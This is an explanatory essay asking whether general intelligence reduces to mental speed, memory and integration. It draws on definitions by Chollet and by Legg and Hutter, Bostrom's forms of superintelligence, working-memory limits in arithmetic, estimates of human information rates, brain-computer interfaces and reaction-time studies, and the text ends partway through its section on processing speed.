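# Does general intelligence reduce to faster and more integrated thinking?

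## What does it mean to reduce intelligence to speed and integration?

General intelligence is the ability to learn and reason across many kinds of problems, including unfamiliar ones. Humans have far more of it than any other animal. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares humans with falcons and whales. A peregrine falcon can dive through the air at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale can dive miles below the surface, but neither can do what the other does. Humans evolved to do neither, yet have built machines that outperform both animals. The supplement concedes that no mature theory yet explains how this versatility works.

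One proposed explanation reduces general intelligence to three quantities: how fast a mind thinks, how much it can consider at once and how well it connects what it knows. On this view, skill at any single task matters little, and a mind far more intelligent than a human's would differ from it mainly in degree. Whether the explanation is right depends largely on how its terms are defined.

### Skill and general intelligence

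Skill is how well a mind performs a particular task, such as multiplication or chess. In people, high skill is decent evidence of general intelligence. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, explains why the same inference fails for machines. No one is born knowing chess, so a human master must have learned it with an ability that would also help them learn other things. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not learn chess with such an ability. Its engineers used their own general intelligence to write a program that could only play chess.

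Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Roughly, each task adds to a system's score in proportion to

skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience).

Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives in practice. Generalization difficulty is how much the final test requires beyond what practice supplied. If two learners start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. The formula divides by priors and experience because engineers could otherwise raise a system's score just by giving it more knowledge or practice. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of its opening to the public, players who were not champions found reliable ways to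 beat it.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, had earlier defined intelligence as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal measure sums an agent's expected reward over every environment a computer could simulate. Each environment has the weight 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so simpler environments count more. Deep Blue excels at chess but fails in almost every other environment, so a crude program that only keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations would outscore it.

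Chollet measures intelligence over the range of tasks that humans care about and rejects a single absolute scale for all minds. Researchers still use both his definition and Legg and Hutter's 2007 measure. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) cites the two as complementary. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, uses the 2007 measure as its reference point for machines beyond the human level.

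Neither definition centers on thinking speed. Legg and Hutter call adding resource limits to a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if limited computing power is a fact of life, the definition need not mention it, and if someone found a way around the limits, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. Their measure does reward fast learning, where fast means needing few observations.

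Chollet mentions time only as one of several kinds of efficiency that a later definition might include. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a test that puts people and AI systems into unfamiliar game-like environments, counts the moves each needs the first time they encounter an environment. Someone who thought a thousand times faster but made the same moves would get the same score.

Some definitions do mention time. Legg and Hutter themselves quote the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who defines intelligence as the optimal use of limited resources, "including time", to achieve goals. A defender of the reduction can also fairly reply that definitions don't name causes. Engine power isn't part of what "winning the race" means, but it may still explain who wins. To meet the other definitions, though, the defender must show that faster thinking yields more skill from the same experience, not just the same answers sooner.

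### The terms

Thinking speed is the number of mental steps a mind takes per second. A speed-up increases this number without changing the mind's method or memory. For example, if two cashiers count the same pile of coins, coin by coin, and one finishes in half the time, the faster cashier takes twice as many steps per second.

Psychologists distinguish several kinds of speed. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the standard classification of human abilities, puts a general factor at the top and broad abilities below it. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a list of 16 of these broad abilities, which lists processing speed, reaction time and the speed of bodily movement separately.

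*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts that theory into a test for machines, with 10 points for each of ten abilities, including speed and working memory. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 in total, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. The score for reasoning about new problems rose from 0 to 7, while the score for speed stayed at 3. On this scale, a large gain in generality came with no gain in speed. However, the test weights the abilities equally to reward breadth, and the 10 points for speed don't estimate how much speed contributes to the other nine abilities.

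Working memory is the few items a mind can hold and manipulate at once. A person uses it to remember a phone number while looking for a pen, and strains it when trying to say the number backwards.

Bandwidth is the rate, in bits per second, at which information enters a mind, leaves it or passes between its parts. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Someone dictating a letter often has the next sentence ready before the typist has finished the last one, because the channel is slower than the thinking. Genewein and colleagues list input and output speed, internal processing speed and working memory as separate advantages of digital minds. They also report an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that people have to form compact abstractions and rich internal models because they can tell each other so little per second. A machine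 with wide channels might never need to do this, so if Lawrence is right, more bandwidth could leave a mind with worse habits of thought.

Integration is the degree to which the parts of a mind, and the facts it knows, can be used together in one line of thought. Many people know that acid dissolves limescale and that vinegar is an acid, but don't think to descale a kettle with vinegar. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats general intelligence as adequate performance across all the main mental domains, on the grounds that an extreme weakness in one usually impairs the whole. This measures balance, which is slightly different from integration, because a mind could have every ability in good order and still fail to combine them.

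Method is the procedure a mind uses on a problem, and it determines how many steps the problem takes. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes two newcomers to a town. Alice memorises the turns from her house to the hardware store, and separately the turns to the grocery store and the office. Beth studies a map. Alice may well be quicker on her own routes, but Beth can find an address she has never visited, avoid rush-hour traffic, or design a street layout for another town. Beth has both a better method and better-integrated knowledge, and the two can be hard to separate.

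The g factor is a statistical factor that captures the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. For example, a pupil who is good at French is more likely than average to be good at mathematics. Because the g factor describes differences among people, it cannot by itself explain what all people have in common. Chollet compares it to physical fitness. Results in running, swimming and sit-ups would also correlate, and a statistician could extract a general factor from them. That factor would not show that fitness is a single thing such as muscle mass, or that a fit person could cope in any environment, such as the surface of Venus.

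### Time, steps and speed

A single formula connects most of these terms:

T = N / r

T is the time a mind takes to solve a problem, r is the number of steps it takes per second, and N is the number of steps its method needs. A speed-up changes only r, while a better method, more memory or better integration can change N.

Suppose someone is looking for a name in a 1,000-page directory and can check one page per second. Reading from the front takes up to 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. If they instead open the book in the middle, discard the half that cannot contain the name and repeat with the remaining half, they need about ten seconds. To match that time by reading from the front, they would have to check 100 pages per second.

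If a task takes a mind time T, the same mind running k times faster finishes it in T / k. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) gives the example of a brain emulation, a computer simulation of a brain, that runs at 10,000 times biological speed and could read a book in a few seconds. A book that takes ten hours to read at biological speed would take the emulation 3.6 seconds, and it would understand exactly what it would have understood in ten hours.

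If a mind cannot represent a problem in a form its method can work on, then N is infinite, so T is infinite too, however fast the mind works. Alice is in that position if she has only her memorised routes and someone gives her a new address. Running through the routes faster will not help her, but a map would.

Memory also affects N in a more ordinary way. A person doing a long multiplication without paper has to redo parts of it each time they forget a digit. Computer scientists deliberately trade memory against speed. A commenter in the online discussion *Speed is the new intelligence* notes that a program can often use less memory if it runs a slower algorithm, or run faster if it uses more memory. Wilks (2019), in a lecture at Gresham College in London, emphasises memory. He argues that enough processors working in parallel can always supply raw speed, whereas recognising a pattern takes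 a large memory with efficient indexing and retrieval. He finds it hard to connect speed itself to any advance in a program's intelligence. His point about retrieval seems sound, but parallel processors can't always supply speed, because some steps have to wait for the result of the step before.

The formula is an idealisation that treats one mind's steps as comparable with another's and leaves out time spent waiting for the outside world. In a living brain, N may also depend on r. If an item fades from working memory after a few seconds, a quicker thinker can finish with it before it fades and has less to repeat, so a higher r brings a lower N. In a true speed-up, items would also fade faster, and this advantage would disappear. So even if we found that quick people reason better, that would not be enough to tell us what a sped-up person could do.

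### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), distinguished three ways an intellect could surpass human intelligence. The EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* defines the first type as a mind with ordinary human abilities that works far faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and becomes more capable by adding members or organising them better. A quality superintelligence, according to the EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*, is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". Bostrom compares this last kind of advantage to the one humans have over other animals.

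In *Superintelligence 5*, her notes for a reading group on Nick Bostrom's book, Katja Grace compares speed, collective and quality superintelligence to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better cakes. She suspects that the collective form is mostly a means to the other two. It works only where a task divides into parts, and it adds communication overhead. A person at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would be only a bit quicker than one. She makes an exception for a group's ability to combine different knowledge and approaches, though a single fast mind might also vary its approach over time.

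In terms of T = N / r, a speed superintelligence has a higher r. A quality superintelligence has a lower N, or a finite N where the human one is infinite. A collective superintelligence raises r for steps its members can take in parallel. The reduction claim is that quality is mostly speed, memory and integration. The claim is appealing partly because speed is easier to quantify. Grace points out that "ten times faster" is clear, but it is not obvious how to multiply quality by a particular factor. Bostrom treats the three forms as distinct, but holds that each could eventually lead to the others.

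### Three versions of the claim

People who defend the reduction may be defending any of three claims, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

The in-principle claim is that any general mind could reach any other's results, given enough time and memory. In the formula, N is finite for a human whenever it is finite for some other mind. The science-fiction writer Greg Egan gives the usual argument in *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009). Once a computer can carry out a small set of basic operations, it can be programmed to do any calculation that any other computer can do, and Egan thinks humans crossed a comparable threshold when they mastered abstract reasoning. This property of computers is called universality, and the physicist David Deutsch makes a related argument about explanations. To support the claim, one would need the theory of computation and reasons to think that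 a person with unlimited paper is universal in this sense. The claim would be false if another mind could solve even one problem that such a person never could. It could still be true if N were so large that a human would need longer than the remaining life of the sun.

The practical claim is that realistic gains in speed, memory and integration would account for most of the difference between a human mind and a superior one. The best evidence would be weaker thinkers catching up with stronger ones on many kinds of problem when given more time or more room for notes. Cases in which a thousandfold speed-up leaves most of the gap, but a new method closes it, would count against the claim.

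If "integration" covers every improvement in how a mind organises its knowledge, then it includes both Beth's map and the halving trick with the directory, and the claim that intelligence reduces to speed and integration can no longer be false. To keep the claim testable, a defender has to say beforehand what is being connected to what, and then check whether reasoning improves.

The human-differences claim is that some people reason better than others because their brains work faster or are better integrated. The claim gains support if quick people also do better on reasoning problems with no time limit, and more if speeding up or slowing down a person changes how well they reason. Timed problems are a poor test because they reward speed whether or not it improves reasoning. Weak correlations would be evidence against the claim, as would strong correlations that disappear once researchers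 control for a common cause, such as general health.

This last claim could be true even if the practical claim is false. For example, engine tuning may explain nearly all the variation in top speed among cars of one model, even though no amount of tuning would make those cars fly.

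## Why are people who can reason about anything so bad at arithmetic?

A hobbyist can build a basic electronic calculator in a weekend. People take years to learn the same operations, and even then they are slow and make frequent mistakes. *Could a digital intelligence be bad at math?*, a post on an online forum, uses this contrast to argue that a digital mind might also be bad at arithmetic. The contrast also seems to support reducing general intelligence to faster and more integrated thinking, because a mind that can reason about almost anything is worse at arithmetic than a simple machine. How much support it gives depends on why people find arithmetic hard, and most of the difficulty comes from memory.

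### What a multiplication demands

To multiply 47 by 86 mentally, someone can split 86 into 80 and 6, multiply 47 by each, and add the results: 3,760 + 282 = 4,042. The table lists the numbers they still need after each step.

| Step | Numbers still needed |
|---|---|
| 40 × 80 = 3,200 | 47, 86, 3,200 |
| 7 × 80 = 560 | 47, 6, 3,200, 560 |
| 3,200 + 560 = 3,760 | 47, 6, 3,760 |
| 40 × 6 = 240 | 7, 6, 3,760, 240 |
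| 7 × 6 = 42 | 3,760, 240, 42 |
| 240 + 42 = 282 | 3,760, 282 |
| 3,760 + 282 = 4,042 | 4,042 |

No step is harder than primary-school arithmetic, but at two points the person has to hold four numbers in mind while keeping track of their place in the procedure. That is about as much as working memory allows. *Artificial Stupidity* repeats psychologist George Miller's estimate of 7 ± 2 items. Psychologist Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that the limit is nearer four when people can't repeat the items to themselves or group several into one. Someone who associates 1945 with the end of a war can hold its digits as a single item, but probably can't do the same with 3760.

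Four-digit multiplication is far beyond this limit. Each digit of one number must be multiplied by each digit of the other, which makes 16 single-digit products, plus the carrying and adding. For 4,736 × 8,219, the four rows of the usual written method are 42,624, 47,360, 947,200 and 37,888,000, which add up to 38,925,184. Someone who adds up the rows as they go has a running total of 1,037,184 when they reach the last row. They must keep those seven digits in mind, along with 4,736 and the 8 they are multiplying it by, which makes twelve digits before counting the row they are working out.

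Paper removes nearly all of this load. A person with a pencil multiplies 6 by 9, writes down the 4 of 54, carries the 5 and moves one place to the left. They never need to remember more than a product, a carried digit and a position, even if the numbers have forty digits. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead wrote in 1911 that good notation works "by relieving the brain of all unnecessary work". Using paper lowers N in the formula T = N / r.

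Thinking faster would help less with arithmetic than having a pencil. A person whose mind ran a thousand times faster would also forget the digits a thousand times sooner, so they would lose track at the same point in the sum. They could make many more attempts per minute and might eventually get the answer, but even a child could do the sum in one attempt by writing the digits down.

Errors also accumulate. Someone who gets each single-digit product right 98% of the time will get all 16 right only about 72% of the time (0.98^16 ≈ 0.72). Working on paper lets a person go back and find mistakes, though it doesn't prevent them.

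### How people do sums

Adults usually recall the answer to 7 × 8, which they memorised as children, instead of working it out. The forum post describes this as a look-up table in verbal memory and calls it "an absolutely bonkers way to implement arithmetic". The post relies on personal experience and a quick look at the literature, but there is better evidence that words help people store quantities.

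The Pirahã, an Amazonian people, have no exact number words. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Pirahã speakers matched even large sets of objects one to one without error, but failed when they had to remember the quantity. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) studied people who do have number words. They recorded from the part of the brain that controls movement and detected some of the participants' inner speech while they counted.

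The procedure seems to need much less language. According to Xie and Alanwar, people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their language to brain damage, can still solve arithmetic and algebra problems. Three men with large left-hemisphere lesions had lost most of their grammar but could still calculate. The simplest reading is that people use number words mainly for storage and calculate by some other means.

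People who get very good at mental arithmetic tend to find other ways to store numbers. Children in some Asian schools learn to calculate on an imagined abacus. Michael Frank and David Barner, who studied such children in India, concluded in 2012 that they hold the abacus in visual memory as a series of columns, each stored as one unit. Verbal distraction disrupted them much less than it did untrained people. In 2001, Mauro Pesenti and colleagues scanned the brain of the German calculating prodigy Rüdiger Gamm while he did sums. Gamm used brain areas that non-experts did not, including some involved in long-term memory, where he seems to have stored intermediate results. The forum post offers a guess that such prodigies use more efficient algorithms than other people, and concludes that neurons can't be the reason most people struggle. These studies fit that guess. Both the children and Gamm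 improved through a method that gave them more storage, so we need not suppose that their brains ran faster.

### Ten bits per second

People might also be bad at arithmetic because information moves too slowly into and out of the human mind. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits per second.

Their method is to ask how many different things a person could do in a given time, counting only differences that matter to the task. A very good typist copying a manuscript produces 120 words a minute, or two words a second. An English word has about five characters. A keyboard has dozens of keys, but English is so predictable that each new character supplies only about one bit of information. So the typist's rate is

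2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

Striking a key slightly harder doesn't change the text, so it adds nothing to the total. Typists slow down sharply when they have to type random characters, so they do depend on the predictability of English. Most people also type well below the expert rate. The New York Times (2024) reports that 168,000 volunteers in a Finnish study averaged 51 words a minute, which is about 4 bits per second by the same calculation.

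Zheng and Meister collected similar figures from laboratory experiments, competitions and paid work. Some of the rows in their table are:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits (world record) | 4.9 |
| Choosing quickly between signals in a laboratory | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at a high rank | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
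| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The laboratory figures go back to the 1950s. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* describes how the psychologist William Hick varied the number of options in a simple choice task and found that reaction time grew with the logarithm of that number. Each doubling of the options added one bit and lengthened reaction time by the same amount, so the rate in bits per second stayed constant.

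The rates in the table differ by a factor of ten, though the rate is supposed to be constant. This is partly because researchers count different things. Speech carries about 39 bits per second if they count sounds, but *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language*, a 2025 review, cites an estimate of about 13 at the level of words. Other experiments give figures lower than any in the table. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) varied how uncertain their stimuli were and how long people saw them. They estimated the capacity of cognitive control, the ability to select what to attend to, at 3 to 4 bits per second. A range from a few bits to a few tens of bits per second would be a safer summary than 10.

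That imprecision matters little to Zheng and Meister's argument, because the number they want to explain is so much larger. One cone cell in the human eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the 6 million cones in one eye about 1.6 billion. Rounding to a billion and dividing by 10 gives a ratio of 10^8, which means the eye takes in about 100 million bits for each bit that ends up affecting behaviour. The ratio is smaller if measured at the optic nerve, which by Zheng and Meister's own estimate carries at most 100 million bits per second, since the retina has already compressed the image. Xie and Alanwar report another estimate of about 10 million. Those figures would lower the ratio to between one and ten million, but a better typist or a more generous way of counting still wouldn't come close to closing the gap.

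Zheng and Meister trace much of the gap to the fact that the senses process a whole scene in parallel, while people deliberate on one thing at a time. A guest at a party can follow any one conversation in the room, but not several at once. Likewise, a person doing long multiplication has to work through the 16 products one after another, while a circuit can compute them all at once.

### The objection from movement

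The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied that 10 bits per second describes deliberate thought and leaves out the unconscious control of movement. According to Xie and Alanwar's summary of their comment, controlling movement occupies most of the neurons in the brain and spinal cord and accounts for most of the information that passes through a person. Sauerbrei told The New York Times that including tasks such as standing, walking and recovering from a trip would produce "a vastly higher bit rate".

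An earlier experiment gives an idea of how much higher. Roos, Oulasvirta and colleagues (2011), in *Let Us Dance Just a Little Bit More*, recorded a professional dancer performing several sequences twice each. They reasoned that any detail she could reproduce was under her control, while anything that differed between performances was noise. They fitted a model that predicted each position from the two before it, so that steady motion counted for nothing, and then compared what was left over in the two performances. For a single measurement, the rate is roughly

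−(R / 2) × log₂(1 − ρ²),

where R is the number of frames per second and ρ is the correlation between the unpredicted parts of the two performances. At 120 frames per second, a correlation of 0.9 gives about 144 bits per second. Roos and colleagues tracked 37 markers on the dancer's body, reduced the overlap between them and added up the results. They got 640 bits per second for a slow adagio and up to 1,653 for a sequence of large leaps.

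That is about a hundred times Zheng and Meister's figure, but it measures something different. Roos and colleagues counted the detail a person can reproduce, whereas Zheng and Meister count new choices between outcomes. Two recordings of someone reciting the same memorised poem will match in thousands of details, even though the reciter decided only to recite it. Zheng and Meister list dancing among the activities for which such a rate would be hard to define. So the objection succeeds against the claim that all human behaviour runs at 10 bits per second, but it doesn't affect the estimate for deliberate tasks. Sauerbrei agrees, and called the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". Mental arithmetic is a conscious task, and so is most of what people mean by reasoning.

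Zheng and Meister also considered whether people learn a great deal unconsciously through their eyes. They drew on an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. Because the kittens moved their heads, they saw the stripes across perhaps 40 of the usual 180 degrees of orientation, so a kitten whose brain adapted perfectly would have learned log₂(180 / 40), or about 2 bits. This seems a weak basis for a general conclusion, because it shows only that one simple statistic contains little information, and a child who grows up in a city is exposed to many more.

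### Would a wider link to a computer speed up thought?

Elon Musk founded Neuralink to build brain-computer interfaces, devices that record or stimulate brain activity directly. One of his reasons is that "we have a bandwidth problem." He said in 2018 that fingers are too slow. On this view, people think much faster than their bodies can express, and a higher-bandwidth link would let them communicate more of their thoughts.

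If the body were the bottleneck, people should do much better on tasks that hardly involve it. Tommy Cherry set a Rubik's cube record in 2023 by inspecting a cube for about 5.5 seconds, putting on a blindfold and solving it in a little over seven seconds. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so during the inspection he took in 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second, with almost no movement. Memorising binary digits requires even less movement and is slower still. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister says that the fingers and the larynx are not a tight bottleneck, because people perceive and act at matching rates. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would exchange about 10 bits per second with a computer, so they suggest that he use a telephone instead.

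Musk has a point about ordinary typing. Someone who types at the average 51 words a minute could roughly triple their output by speaking at 160, the rate Zheng and Meister give for a comfortable presentation. But that gain requires only a microphone, and further gains look modest. Xie and Alanwar put the reading speed for non-fiction at 238 words a minute. A mental typewriter that worked as fast as people read would still be less than twice as fast as speech.

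Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains why adding electrodes need not bring a proportional benefit. "Bandwidth" can mean the amount of neural signal a device records, the number of distinct brain states a decoder can identify in that signal, or the rate at which a person can form and express something they mean. Large gains in recording can leave the rate of expression almost unchanged. *SONIC*, a preprint about an implant made by the company Paradromics, reports a high decoding rate in sheep that weren't expressing anything. Researchers played rapid tones to the sheep and identified the tones from activity in the auditory cortex at over 200 bits per second, which is more than human speech carries.

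Interfaces that let people communicate are much slower. Zheng and Meister cite one that turned imagined handwriting into text at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second, and another that decoded attempted speech at 62 words a minute. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* found that a mouse carried about 5 to 6 bits per second and the Brainfingers interface less than 0.5. Such devices can greatly help someone who can't speak or move. Jiang also expects further improvement, because richer recordings make decoding more accurate even when the final message is only a few bits.

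Jiang expects diminishing returns mainly because someone has to decide what to say. A decoder with access to more of the brain will also pick up words a person is only considering or has decided not to say. Someone writing a tactful email, for example, may think of three tactless versions first. If the device sends only what the user confirms, confirming becomes the slow step. Jiang describes physical skill similarly. A person solving a Rubik's Cube decides to turn a face, and practised movements, reflexes and the cube's mechanics handle the details, so complicated behaviour needs only a slow stream of decisions.

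Jiang adds an argument from evolution. Across mammals, brain volume varies by a factor of several thousand, yet the frequencies of the main brain rhythms barely change, perhaps because every brain has to keep time with similar muscles. This is suggestive, but nobody knows how to convert the frequency of a brain rhythm into thoughts per second. Jiang also concedes that existing measurements all come from people acting through their bodies, and that the size of any faster inner stream of thought is an open empirical question. Jiang concentrates on bodily skills such as playing the piano and sets aside the possibility of writing facts directly into memory, which might help a mind more than a faster output channel would.

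The multiplication at the start of this section shows roughly how much a wider link could help reasoning. There are 90 × 90 = 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, so specifying one takes about 13 bits. The problem determines the answer, so the answer contains no more information than that. At 10 bits per second, taking in the problem and giving the answer would need about 1.3 seconds each. If a person takes 20 seconds in total, an infinitely fast link would save 2.6 seconds, because the other 17.4 are spent thinking.

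### The argument from arithmetic

A simple circuit can multiply better than any human but can do nothing else, so skill at one task is little evidence of general intelligence. Wiring a circuit that simple into a person's mind would fix their poor arithmetic, which suggests that the defect was never an important part of their intelligence. Chess suggests the same, since programs that can do nothing else also beat people at it.

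The first step is sound, and it agrees with Chollet's point about Deep Blue. Being good or bad at one task doesn't determine whether a mind is general. But this only shows that a single skill is weak evidence. Skills still matter when taken together, because a mind that was poor at most tasks would not be generally intelligent.

Commenters on the forum post objected to the second step. One wrote that people can already use calculators and chess engines, so an artificial mind would gain nothing from them except perhaps "a bit more bandwidth". Another replied that a calculator would, for practical purposes, be part of the AI.

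How much a wired-in calculator would improve on a pocket calculator depends on the work. To multiply 4,736 by 8,219, a person spends perhaps five seconds pressing keys and reading the display. A wired-in calculator would save those five seconds, which is very little compared with the time the pocket calculator already saves. But if a line of thought needs 1,000 multiplications, each chosen in light of the last result, handling the pocket calculator takes 83 minutes. With a link that takes a hundredth of a second, it takes ten seconds. People can sometimes avoid the delay by writing a program that does all the multiplications at once, but not if they have to think after each result. The two calculators differ only in bandwidth, but that can make a large difference when calculation and thought alternate quickly.

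The owner of either kind of calculator still has to recognize when to use it. A shopper with one in their pocket may still buy the jar that is worse value because it didn't occur to them to compare the price per gram.

People are bad at arithmetic mainly because they have a small working memory, which they also use for everything else they think about. Someone working out who sits next to whom from six clues will lose track much as someone multiplying four-digit numbers does. A pencil helps with both problems, while a calculator helps only with the multiplication. This supports the part of the reduction that concerns memory, and it is a reason to expect that some weaknesses at single tasks, including arithmetic, are evidence about the whole mind.

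A different commenter denied that people are bad at mathematics, arguing that the brain solves a difficult problem about trajectories and muscles to throw a ball through a hoop, and that people call "math" only the part they find hard. The objection from movement makes this more plausible, since the brain processes a great deal of information to control the body. But people can't use that processing to add numbers. Someone else in the thread mentioned experiments in which people tried to add by drawing a line as long as two shorter lines together. After a lot of training, they were still off by a few percent, which is accurate enough for a basketball shot but not for a bank account. Anyone can try the task, but the figure is only hearsay because no one in the thread named a study.

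### Uneven skills in AI systems

The forum post predicted that a digital mind which had to learn arithmetic might learn it as clumsily as people do. This held for some years. One commenter noted that addition was a standard challenge for recurrent neural networks, an older design that reads its input one item at a time, because they did it so badly. In 2023, Nouha Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. GPT-4 ran on chips that perform trillions of multiplications per second, but it had no way to use them directly on the problem in its prompt, just as a thrower can't use their motor system to do arithmetic.

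Developers largely fixed models' weakness at arithmetic with the same remedies that work for people. Models now write out intermediate steps, as a person would on paper, and can call a calculator or write a short program. On the ten-ability test by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, the mathematics score rose from 4 out of 10 for GPT-4 to 10 for GPT-5 in 2025. Both models scored 0 on storing new long-term memories, a deficit that in a person with GPT-5's knowledge of mathematics would mean a serious brain injury.

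Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think that such profiles will persist, and that they make it a mistake to rank minds on a single scale of intelligence. Like Legg and Hutter, they define general intelligence by success at goals across many environments. But there are a great many possible goals and environments, and no single correct way to weight them. One set of weights might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while another equally reasonable set would give a very different number. Human abilities are uneven by this standard too. They mention people's very limited working memory, slow arithmetic and inability to do two demanding things at once, and add that nobody can calculate a hundred digits of pi in their head.

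Chilson and Schwitzgebel call a mind "familiar" to the extent that it thinks as people do and "strange" to the extent that it does not. A strange mind will make mistakes that no person would make. For example, an image classifier may take a strawberry for a toy poodle, and critics have used such errors to argue that the classifier understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, which might look just as ridiculous to a mind that didn't fall for them. By the same reasoning, they warn against inferring broad ability from a high score on an IQ test.

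Their case is strongest when two minds have very different profiles, and weaker within our own species. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who held that different intellectual skills correlate poorly in people, but people who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others, a pattern known as the g factor. They accept that IQ tests may capture something broader in humans, but argue that nobody should assume the same correlation in a machine.

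The weighting of tasks also makes no difference when one system beats another on every task. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages over AI because its design is so different from theirs, but the argument about weights doesn't support this prediction.

This means the reduction's "most of the difference between a human mind and a superior one" may have no single size. Defenders of the practical claim can still test it on one kind of problem at a time, as with the multiplication, where memory and method explain most of the gap and bandwidth very little. They can also compare a person with a faster-thinking version of the same person without weighting different abilities, because the faster one, in a world that keeps up, finishes every task sooner and does none worse. But comparing that faster person with a machine that never drops a digit and can't remember the previous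 day requires deciding how much each ability is worth.

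## Do people who think faster reason better?

People who react quickly in simple tasks tend to score higher on intelligence tests, though early researchers disagreed about this. *Processing Speed and Executive Attention as Causes of Intelligence* (Mashburn, Barnett and Engle, 2023) describes an 1894 study of more than 1,100 schoolchildren, in which the children whom teachers called bright reacted faster than those they called dull. In 1901 Clark Wissler found no such link among students at Columbia University, probably in part because students at an elite university differ too little in ability for the link to show. Later studies confirmed the link, but it supports the human-differences claim only if speed produces the better reasoning, which is much harder to establish.

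### Four measures of mental speed

Reaction time is the time between a signal and a person's response to it. In *Is General Intelligence Little More Than the Speed of Higher-Order Processing?*, Schubert, Hagemann and Frischkorn (2017) showed people a row of squares and asked them to press a key as soon as a cross appeared in one of them. People took 316 milliseconds on average when they knew which square to watch, 383 when there were two possible squares, and 477 when there were four. Each doubling added about 80 milliseconds on average, in line with Hick's finding from the 1950s. Some researchers prefer to measure this increase per doubling, called the slope, because the raw time also includes seeing the cross and moving a finger. Mashburn and colleagues cite a 1964 experiment in which raw reaction times did not correlate with intelligence scores, but the slope did, at −0.39.

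The inspection time test doesn't depend on how fast a person moves. A screen briefly shows two lines of different lengths, then covers them with a pattern. The person can take as long as they like to say which line was longer. Their inspection time is the shortest exposure at which they reliably answer correctly.

Researchers can also time the brain's response directly. Electrodes on the scalp pick up a series of electrical peaks after each signal, and the delay between the signal and a peak is called the peak's latency. The peaks at around 100 milliseconds mostly reflect sensory processing. A later peak, the P3, comes after about 300 milliseconds and accompanies processes such as evaluating the signal and updating working memory.

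Drift rate comes from the diffusion model, a mathematical model of choices between two answers. In the model, people collect noisy evidence until the total reaches a threshold for one of the answers. Drift rate is the average speed at which the total moves towards the correct answer. Suppose the threshold is 10 units of evidence away and the drift rate is 20 units per second. Ignoring the noise, the decision takes half a second, and seeing the signal and pressing the key might add another 0.3 seconds. A more cautious person with the same drift rate who waits for 15 units takes three-quarters of a second to decide. Researchers can separate caution from drift rate by fitting the model to people's errors as well as their response times.

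### Why the correlations range from 0.24 to 0.89

Sheppard and Vernon (2008), in *Intelligence and speed of information-processing*, reviewed 172 studies with 53,542 participants. The average correlation between intelligence and mental speed was −0.24, which is negative because people with higher scores tended to have shorter times. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, about 6%. Knowing a stranger's reaction time would reduce our typical error in guessing their IQ from 15 points to about 14.6.

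Inspection time correlates somewhat more strongly with intelligence. In a 2001 meta-analysis, Jennifer Grudnik and John Kranzler found an average correlation of −0.30, or −0.51 after correcting for measurement error and similar problems.

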